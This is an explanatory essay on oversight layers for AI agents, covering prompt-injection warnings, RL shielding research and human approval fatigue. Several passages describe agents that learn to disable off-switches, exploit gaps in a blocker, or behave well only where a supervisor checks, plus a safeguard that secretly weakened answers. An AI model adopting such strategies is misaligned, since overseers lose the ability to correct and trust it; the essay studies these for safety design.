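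### Adding a warning instead of removing content

An oversight layer can also act on what the agent reads. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate check scans web pages, files and command output for prompt injection before the agent receives them. If the check flags something, it leaves the content in place and adds a warning to treat it with suspicion and return to the user's request. Similarly, when the classifier flags the work of a subagent, to which the main agent has delegated part of a task, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning at the top.

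A false alarm does little harm if the filter only adds a warning. A developer researching prompt injection will want the agent to read pages full of example attacks, and a filter that deleted the attacks would make the task impossible. Deleting them silently would be worse, since the agent might make something up to fill the gap. With a warning, though, the agent still reads the hostile text and has to heed the advice.

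*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) suggests that agents notice warnings on suspect data. Their stated confidence drops, and many mention the warning. But the outcome depends far less on which model is used when the software running the agent's commands decides how to handle a bad result. A warning is therefore a weak safeguard for an unreliable agent, and it makes sense that Anthropic also checks the action that follows.

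It is hard to tell how much Anthropic's warnings contribute. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired for the July tests, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. But even without any safeguards, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so there was almost nothing left for a warning to prevent.

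## What an AI agent learns from being overridden

A denial message influences an agent only while the message stays in its context, but training on the record of a block changes the agent itself, and that change can remain after the oversight layer is removed.

Most research on what an agent learns from being overridden comes from reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the standard terms. At each step, the agent observes a state s, such as its position, and takes an action a. The environment then returns a numerical reward R(s, a) and moves to a new state s′. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. The agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Many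 algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected total after taking action a in state s, and then mostly pick the action with the highest estimate.

When an oversight layer replaces an action, the training program has two actions but only one reward, so its developer has to decide which action to credit with the reward.

### Shields before and after the choice

A shield is a module that removes or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. A preemptive shield comes before the agent and gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield comes after the agent and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

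Both kinds have to look ahead. In one of the paper's examples, a water tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, letting in up to 2 litres per second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since opening it at 94 could add 6 litres before the valve may close. Building such a shield requires a rough model of the tank, but no knowledge of how the agent works.

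An agent with a preemptive shield never proposes a forbidden action, so it has no overrides to learn from. The token shield that Anand and colleagues tried on language models is preemptive. A post-posed shield can override the agent silently, and a developer can add one after training.

Agents seem to do better when they choose from a list of safe actions than when a shield corrects their choices. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) reports this result from tests of both designs on problems such as cruise control. But nobody can list every safe command for a coding agent, so its oversight layer usually has to judge commands after the agent has written them.

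### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the agent proposes one action, the shield runs another, and the environment returns a reward. If the program credits the reward to the executed action, it updates the estimate for that action but not for the proposed one. If it credits the reward to the proposed action, the agent learns as though that action had produced the reward. The developer can also penalize the proposed action because the shield blocked it.

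Alshiekh and colleagues always assign the reward to the executed action and consider two ways to treat the blocked proposal. If they penalise it, the agent learns that the proposal was bad without carrying it out, but isn't guaranteed to stop proposing it. If they give it the same reward as the replacement, training does not discourage unsafe proposals, because the shield replaces each one with a safe action. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

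Their experiments don't strongly support penalties. In one, a simulated robot had to visit two areas of a grid in order without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The only agent to find the best route received no penalties and submitted three ranked choices at each step, so the shield could often use one of the agent's own alternatives. Shielded agents with penalties, or with only one choice per step, settled on worse routes.

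In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) combined blocks with penalties in three Atari games. A human watched the agent play for about four and a half hours. Whenever an action was about to cause what the team had defined as a catastrophe, the human replaced it and gave the agent a penalty instead of the game's reward. A classifier called the Blocker then learned to copy the human's decisions and took over. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. The agent mastered the game without causing any catastrophes, while an agent with no oversight caused more than ten thousand.

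Even so, the agent still proposed a catastrophic move about once every 80 episodes. When the team froze its learning, the rate fell to about one in 330, and when they also made it always take its top-rated action, the rate fell to zero. They attribute the continued proposals to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites something a network has already learned. Once an agent stops proposing a move, it no longer receives penalties for it, so it gradually forgets to avoid the move and eventually tries it again.

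The Blocker did worse in Road Runner, where agents often learn to die on purpose at the end of the first level because replaying part of it earns more points than playing the harder second level. The Blocker stopped the usual ways of dying, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could die by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, a position the Blocker apparently failed to recognise. Training favoured the deaths that the Blocker missed, because they earned extra points without the penalty for being caught, so the agent needed no notion of deceiving anyone.

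An agent that learns from being blocked also gives the oversight layer fewer examples to learn from. Early in training, the agent attempted a catastrophe in about one Pong frame in 166, and the human needed four hours to label 120 attempts. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, the rate fell to about one in 100,000. Saunders and colleagues calculate that collecting 120 examples at that rate, with the same 0.8 seconds per frame, would have taken 110 days.

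### An agent that can switch the layer off

The choice of credit matters most when the agent can affect the layer itself. Suppose an agent has three actions and future rewards count in full. Action A pays 10, but 80% of the time the layer replaces it with an action that pays 0. Action B pays 6, and the layer always allows it. Action D costs 1 and switches the layer off, after which the agent can take A and collect 10. With enough experience, its estimates settle at these values:

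| Action | Credit to proposed actions | Credit to executed actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| D | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 10 = 9 |

If the program credits proposed actions, the agent disables the layer. If it credits executed actions, it assigns the zeros to the replacement action, and the estimate for A reflects only the occasions when A ran. Switching the layer off then appears to lose 1 for no gain, so the agent leaves it on.

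But that agent keeps proposing A. It earns 2 on average when it could earn 6 from B, and it never learns to work within the limit. A developer would at least see the long run of blocked attempts in the log.

Penalising blocks makes the problem in this example worse. If the agent loses p for each block, the estimate for A becomes 0.2 × 10 − 0.8p, or 2 − 0.8p, while D stays at 9 because nothing blocks the agent once the layer is off. This holds even if the program otherwise credits executed actions, because A's average now includes the penalties from the times A was proposed but blocked. The agent then learns about the layer from the penalties, which crediting executed actions had prevented.

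### Modified-action decision processes

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give the general theory. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They add one element to it and define a modified-action Markov decision process as

(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, γ).

Here S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, and P_S(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The new element, P_A(a | π, s), is the probability that action a runs in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without an oversight layer, P_A(a | π, s) is π(a | s). Since P_A can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would behave in other states before letting it proceed.

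An algorithm can respond to overrides by moving towards states where they are rarer, for instance by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this an adversarial state incentive. The algorithm can also adjust its policy to avoid triggering overrides, for instance by appearing harmless to an inspector. They call this an adversarial policy incentive.

Whether an algorithm has either incentive depends on the equation it solves. Q-learning looks for values that satisfy

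Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. P_A appears nowhere in this equation, so Q-learning arrives at the same policy as it would in a world without overrides. The proof assumes that every action still runs often enough in every state for the algorithm to learn its value.

Sarsa, another common algorithm, uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum. An oversight layer makes "the next action" ambiguous. Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's policy and, like Q-learning, ignores overrides. Empirical Sarsa uses the action that ran, so it ignores an override of the current action but takes later ones into account. Evolution strategies try many policies and keep those with the highest total reward. They respond to anything that affects that total, which gives them both incentives.

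Crediting executed actions doesn't always keep an agent from learning to disable the layer, as Empirical Sarsa shows. Suppose the agent in the example first either continues without penalty or takes D, then chooses between A and B. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa both value continuing at 10, the estimate for A, and leave the layer on. Empirical Sarsa learns from the action executed after the agent continued, which was A 20% of the time and the replacement 80% of the time. It values continuing at 2 and D at 9, so it disables the layer.

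Langlois and Everitt tested the theory by letting an agent choose whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task properly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward adds 1 in either place. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, for a reward of −3. They also ran two small navigation tasks, one with an off switch and one with a bottle of whisky that gives a small reward but makes most later moves random.

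| Algorithm | Simulation test | Reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Picks reality, tries to exploit, has to abort | −3 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Picks reality, tries to exploit, has to abort | −3 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Picks the simulation and exploits it | 1 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Picks reality and exploits it, but completes the task properly in the simulation | 3 | Yes | No |

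The rewards leave out the 10% of episodes in which the environment reversed the agent's first choice. In the simulation test, each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 training runs. The off-switch results were less consistent, with individual Virtual Sarsa runs switching between strategies late in training.

Penalising behaviour that an overseer flags can teach an agent to hide it instead of giving it up. The evolution strategy earned 3, compared with the 2 an honest agent would have earned, by behaving well only where the supervisor looked. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are preferable here despite their low scores, because their failed attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

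The whisky test shows a drawback of ignoring overrides. These algorithms can't distinguish a supervisor's correction from a damaged motor, since both make the executed action differ from the proposed one, so an agent that ignores corrections will also ignore the damage. Developers can sometimes separate the two kinds of change by recording the executed action when a supervisor steps in and the proposed action when the agent is drunk, so that its stumbling counts as part of the environment. This isn't possible if the override depends on what the agent would do in other states.

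Earlier tests with neural networks had similar results. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, had an agent walk through a corridor where it had a 50% chance of being interrupted, unless it took a longer path to press a button that disabled the interruptions. A2C, which adjusts its policy directly, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not, but the team first had to change its program so that it credited the executed action. A developer could easily get this wrong without noticing.

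Rainbow did no better than A2C when the supervisor used punishment. In another test by Leike and colleagues, a supervisor was present in half of the episodes and punished the agents for taking a shortcut. The agents could see whether the supervisor was present, and both learned to take the shortcut when it was absent. Q-learning ignores changes to an agent's actions but not to its reward, so it offers no protection once the oversight layer starts penalizing the agent.

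### Safe interruptibility

Langlois and Everitt extended an idea from Orseau and Armstrong (2016). *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, which gives it a reward of 0. Trying to carry a box therefore earns the robot 0.5 on average, less than it gets for sorting, so it learns to stay indoors. By protecting the robot from rain, the human has accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job.

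Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the world. With an interruption policy π_INT, such as standing still, the robot follows

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s),

where I(s) says how strongly state s calls for an interruption and θ caps the probability of one. An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy π still approaches the best policy for a world with no further interruptions, however often the human has interrupted it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes the goal in plainer terms as learning how the environment works without learning the pattern of interruptions.

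Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa lacks it. Sarsa gains it if it updates on an action drawn from the agent's own policy, as Virtual Sarsa does. They also prove a weaker version for an idealised agent that can learn any computable, deterministic environment, so high capability alone doesn't make an agent resist interruption.

The cap θ may approach 1 over time but can't start there, because an agent can't learn the value of an action it never gets to take. A hard limit blocks the same action every time, so the proof doesn't cover hard limits. In the worked example, if the layer replaced A every time, the agent's estimate for A would never change, and its behaviour would depend on that initial guess.

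Policy-search methods are a bigger gap. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether all of them can be made safely interruptible, and A2C, which belongs to this family, pressed the button. Developers commonly train language-model agents with related methods, which make the agent's own outputs more or less likely depending on the reward that followed. If a layer silently swaps a command, the agent's transcript still contains the proposed one, and training will probably credit that. This is the arrangement under which the agent in the worked example disables the layer. Small grid worlds can't tell us how often a large language model would find and learn such a strategy, but a developer can reduce the risk by leaving overridden steps out of the update or by putting the layer's settings where the agent can't reach them. (Leaving steps out can introduce a bias of its own, as Orseau and Armstrong warn.)

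### Training with a filter, then removing it

Roboticists often want the opposite of safe interruptibility. They train a robot with a safety filter, a post-posed shield for continuous movements, and hope the robot learns where the filter intervenes. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that a robot's policy learns strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. *FAITH* (2026) gets a similar effect without a safety term in the robot's reward, because a policy trained through the filter can adapt to the filter's interventions.

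An agent that adapts to its overrides is useful, but dangerous if it can alter the filter that overrides it. A walking robot usually has no action that switches its filter off, so it can avoid overrides only by walking more carefully. A coding agent may be able to edit the configuration file that controls its oversight layer, so the robotics results don't show that letting a coding agent learn from its blocks is safe.

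Constant corrections from a safety filter need not limit what an agent can learn. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained under a suitable filter can reach the best performance that the safety constraint allows, provided the same filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* also calls using the same filter in training and deployment critical.

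*CBF-RL* (2025) tested what happens when the filter is removed. It trained simulated agents to reach a goal among obstacles in four ways: with a filter, with a safety term in the reward, with both, and with neither. The agent trained with only a filter did well while the filter was on and much worse without it. In one example from over 1,000 random test environments, only the agent trained with both reached the goal with the filter off.

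A filter alone teaches little, because an agent that steers at a wall and gets turned aside has no reason to steer differently. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a benefit that a shielded agent can concentrate on its task without learning by trial and error how to escape an adversary. This benefit lasts only while the shield stays on, because if someone removes it, the agent faces the adversary with no practice at escaping.

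Saunders and colleagues ran a version of this experiment too. A human first blocked all of an agent's catastrophes, then the blocking stopped and the agent received only penalties. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could earn in an episode. Its catastrophes became rare, but the rate did not seem to be heading for zero in any of the three games. Penalties are therefore not a full substitute for the oversight layer, even for an agent that has trained under both.

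A safety term helped in *CBF-RL*, while a penalty for blocks made things worse in the worked example. These results are compatible if a penalty helps when it is tied to the danger rather than to the block. If the developer subtracts q from the agent's reward every time it proposes A, whether the layer is on or off, then D is worth 9 − q, A is worth 2 − q, and B becomes the best choice when q exceeds 3. However, something other than the layer has to recognise A after the layer is off. In a simulator, a program can measure the distance to a wall at any time, but for a coding agent, the classifier that blocks dangerous commands may be the only detector the developer has.

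Cao and colleagues try to make the filter more informative to the agent. Like the layer on the F-16, theirs blends the proposed action with a safe one, whose weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the danger grows. Until λ reaches 1, different proposals still lead to different results, so the agent can learn which were better. The blend also multiplies the variance of the agent's random exploration by (1 − λ)², so only a quarter of the variance remains at λ = 0.5. In their simulations, this method matched or beat other safe-learning methods. It suits actions that can be blended, such as steering and braking, but not commands that can't be partly carried out, such as deleting a database.

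### What people learn from being overridden

Human learners can use a reason in a way that an algorithm receiving only a number can't. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019), in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, studied a sample of 32 million posts on the discussion site Reddit, whose moderators explain some removals but not others. Users who received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. The study was observational, so part of the difference may come from which communities explain their removals and which users receive the explanations.

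A user whose post is removed without a reason learns only about that post, but knowing the rule would help them with later posts too. Reasons could also help oversight layers that learn from people. Saunders and colleagues suggest recording why each action was catastrophic, since a Blocker might then need fewer examples, although people would take longer to write the extra labels.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how well pilots keep their skills when automation does much of the flying. They had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, even among those who said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without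 a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

Hand-flying also suffers when pilots get too little practice. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 airline pilots flew a precision approach manually. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

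These studies concern automation that flies most of the route, not envelope protection, which rarely acts. The pilots had also learned to fly before the automation took over, so they are a poor comparison for an agent that has always had a filter. They are more like the Pong agent, which learned to avoid a catastrophe and then forgot how once it stopped encountering the situation. Airlines counter this kind of forgetting by scheduling manual practice in simulators, and a developer could try something similar by mixing old blocked actions into an agent's later training.

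## How often to interrupt the human

Airline pilots lose skills they rarely use, and a developer who approves an agent's commands has a similar problem. Nearly every command is harmless, so the developer gets used to clicking "approve" and has little practice at spotting a dangerous command. An oversight layer that reported every intervention would add more messages to the same screen. Aircraft designers had the same problem with cockpit alarms, and regulators now restrict what may interrupt a pilot.

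### How cockpits ration alerts

The FAA's certification rule for airliner alerts, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), ranks alerts by how quickly the crew must notice and respond to them.

| Alert | Crew has to know | Crew has to act | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Yes, but not immediately | Possibly later | Any except red or green |

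Warnings and cautions must get the crew's attention through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the guidance accompanying the rule, allows an advisory to be a message in a place that pilots check regularly. Maintenance and status messages rank below advisories and should not interfere with alerts.

Under the same guidance, a condition that the crew doesn't need to know about should raise no alert. The crew may not need to know that one of several sensors has failed, but they do need to know when a system's only sensor fails. By that standard, a false reading from the single sensor feeding MCAS should have raised an alert. Designers should also hold back an alert when the distraction would be dangerous, and they can merge alerts caused by one fault.

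Airbus applies similar thinking to its switches. In its "dark cockpit", a panel with no lights on means the systems are set for flight (Airbus, 2017). Planet Lean, a magazine about lean management, describes the older alternative, in which crews used much of their attention to confirm that readings were normal and could take a long time to find one that wasn't.

Pilots can take reassurance from an unlit warning panel only if a failed alarm would also turn on a light. On Air France 447, the stall warning stopped because the computers had rejected the data they were receiving. The FAA expects manufacturers to analyse what happens when a system and its alert both fail. An AI oversight layer that sends no alerts when all is well needs the same analysis.

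Pilots can silence a faulty alarm, but the rule forbids putting the control where they could operate it out of habit, and the cockpit must show clearly that the alarm is off. Permission prompts for AI agents often have an "Always Allow" button where users are likely to click it out of habit. In a small study of 16 users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 used this button just to get rid of prompts, and only three read prompts carefully.

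### Why most alerts are false

Designers usually set alarm thresholds low, because missing an emergency is worse than raising a false alarm. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting cry-wolf effect, in which operators who hear many false alarms respond more slowly and less often.

Experiments disagree about how closely people's response to alarms follows the false-alarm rate. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people looking for hazards in road scenes ignored the warning sounds whether they were more or less reliable. Some earlier simulator studies also found that drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. One found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. A modest cut in false alarms may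 therefore do little to make people pay attention to alarms again.

Even a good checker will raise mostly false alarms if danger is rare enough. Let r be the share of actions that are dangerous, m the share of dangerous actions that the checker misses, and f the share of harmless actions that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is

r(1 − m) / [r(1 − m) + (1 − r)f].

In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 actions are dangerous and the checker has the error rates that Anthropic first reported for auto mode, m = 17% and f = 0.4%. The checker raises 483 alerts, and about 17% of them are real.

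| Dangerous actions per 100,000 | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 100 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 10 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| 1 | About 1 | 400 | 0.2% |

When dangerous actions fall from 100 to 1, the developer still has about 400 alerts to read, but almost none of them are real. So a safer agent makes its checker's alerts less worth reading, unless the checker improves too. For half of the alerts to be real when there are 100 dangerous actions, the false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.08%, a fifth of Anthropic's figure.

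The miss rate also depends heavily on the task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a miss rate of 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks. At that rate, only 19 of about 419 alerts would be real.

### Anthropic's test of human reviewers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic tested how well people do when an agent asks them to approve its commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the dangerous command, which did not run even if approved.

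The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked and approved the other 800. They caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

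Anthropic makes the product and had a commercial reason to want this result. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command destroyed it, which probably made them less careful. The drop from 17% to 5% may partly reflect who reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly see more of them. Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If there were only a handful, the 89% comes from far fewer than 1,053 separate tests of the classifier. These problems are unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but 13.6% is probably an underestimate for a developer guarding a live database.

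Real usage gives weaker evidence in the same direction. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts (93% in Anthropic's earlier account). This doesn't prove carelessness, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9%. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting a task, but they may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, which is seldom a reason to reject a single command.

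Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety pipeline had flagged all of them, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for it. A score of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database, which holds a business's live data. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

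However, users chose their own mode, and some save manual approval for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches from auto mode to checking each command himself when the agent works on production systems. Habits like his would make manual approval look more dangerous than it is.

### Fatigue and poor prompts

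Independent researchers have found similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. People tend to overrate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

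Many users escape by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do to the files. (A few reports had both problems.)

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer Claude Code users let everything run without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, users go from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns to about 9%. Approving fewer actions individually and interrupting more often may be a better use of their attention, but an interruption can come too late to stop a deletion.

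People also approve dangerous actions for reasons other than fatigue. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests in a session of about 20 minutes. Half of the requests were unsafe, so participants had good reason to stay alert. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows.

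| Prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Also the exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it could be chance, since the adjusted reduction of 7.9 percentage points has a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The better prompts take 33 seconds each to review, so the 483 alerts in the example would take about four and a half hours, and all 100,000 actions would take more than 900 hours.

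Hossain's volunteers still caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, even with the shortest prompt. One likely reason is that half of their requests were unsafe, while each of Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Psychologists have found the same pattern in visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a search for people who resist this effect, because the effect matters in cancer screening and security checks, but a software company can't easily select its users for such resistance.

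More effort from the reviewer doesn't always help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing agents ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, even though their success at finding defects varied a lot.

### Does asking less often help?

If fatigue were the only problem, people should judge better when they get fewer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested three designs on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

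People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven actions that went too far. When a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, people blocked 53.9%, so the shorter list did not make them noticeably more careful. People who wrote their own rules in advance blocked only about 40%. They could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an action that went too far, they approved it two-thirds of the time.

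Some of those actions were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, and participants may have approved them because they liked the idea. Eighteen prompts are also too few to produce the decline that Anthropic saw after 50. The study is still a reason not to assume that attention saved on one prompt goes to the next. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached a compatible result in a simulation with an assumed level of fatigue. Fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered.

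The outcome also depends on what happens to an action while the person decides. Suppose the checker passes its 483 alerts, 83 of them for dangerous actions, to a reviewer who can approve or reject each action. A reviewer who caught 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, would stop 11 of the 83. At the rates in Hossain's experiment, a reviewer would stop 37 with the shortest prompt and 63 with the best one. A checker that blocked every action it flagged would stop all 83, along with 400 harmless actions.

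These rates come from very different settings, so the exact numbers mean little. But a reviewer who can approve flagged actions will always let some dangerous actions through. This is a reason to block first and let the agent look for another route, as Claude Code and Codex do. The developer then hears about a block only if the agent gets stuck, as happened in three of the 720 reviews that Trębacz and colleagues describe.

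### Logging, notifying and interrupting

An oversight layer can tell the developer about an intervention in three ways. It can log the intervention for anyone who looks. It can notify the developer afterwards, for instance in a summary at the end of the task. Or it can interrupt the developer and stop work until they answer.

An interruption is worthwhile when the developer's answer could change the outcome and a later answer could not. Reversibility is therefore a natural test, but used alone it would cause too many interruptions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, based on a model's judgement of nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' agents. At that rate, an agent that interrupted before every irreversible action would do so 800 times in 100,000 actions, more often than the checker in the example raises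 an alert. Many of those actions would be something like sending a routine email. The layer also has to consider how much damage the action could do and whether the user clearly asked for it.

The following division would keep interruptions for the cases that need them:

| Intervention | How to report it |
|---|---|
| The layer replaces a password with a coded reference and the task is unaffected | Log |
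| The layer blocks an action and the agent finds a safe alternative | Log, with a count in the final summary |
| A block means that part of the task remains undone | Notify afterwards |
| Several blocks share a cause, such as a server missing from the settings | Send one notification |
| The task needs an irreversible, high-stakes action that the user may or may not want | Interrupt before it runs |
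| The layer has failed or someone has switched it off | Pause the agent and interrupt |

Few of these cases are as urgent as a cockpit warning. An aircraft keeps flying while its crew reads a message, but a coding agent can usually wait, and a blocked command does no damage in the meantime. The developer can therefore answer at the next convenient break. A case is urgent when something harmful is already running, such as an upload of private data.

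Some teams already require human review in similar cases. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, which can't be taken back once someone has read them. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and the researchers recommend that prompts show whether an action is reversible.

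For mistakes that the agent can undo, the developer can check a batch of steps at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people supervise agents and repair their errors, checking either along the way or only once at the end. Checking along the way cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it.

A simplified calculation shows how to space such checks. Suppose each check takes c seconds, each step takes t seconds, and a share p of steps goes wrong. Checking every k steps costs c/k seconds per step. A mistake wastes about k/2 steps before the developer finds it, which adds ptk/2 seconds per step. The total is smallest at

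k = √(2c / pt).

With 30-second checks, 20-second steps and a 2% error rate, the best interval is about 12 steps. Halving the error rate lengthens it only to about 17. The formula assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong, so it doesn't apply to deleting a database that has no backup. The agent has to ask before doing that, even if the last check was one step ago.

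## Safeguards hidden from users

An intervention recorded only in a log still lets a developer find out later what happened. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with a safeguard that weakened some answers without any notice to the user. The company ended the secrecy the next day, after an outcry.

### The Fable 5 safeguards

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with extra safeguards. Most of these used a visible fallback, in which the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. This happened when a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

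Anthropic made an exception for requests to help build frontier language models, the most capable kind. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. If a user asked about subjects such as the infrastructure for training large models or the design of AI chips, Fable would still answer, but less effectively, and the safeguards would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic named three possible methods:

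- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives, for example by adding instructions the user didn't write.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers that software adds to the model's internal activity as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of the model's weights, often a small add-on, and leaves the rest alone.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations could be large. If they produced 0.1% of all traffic, about 30% of their requests would get a weakened answer, or about 3% if they were heavy users and produced 1%.

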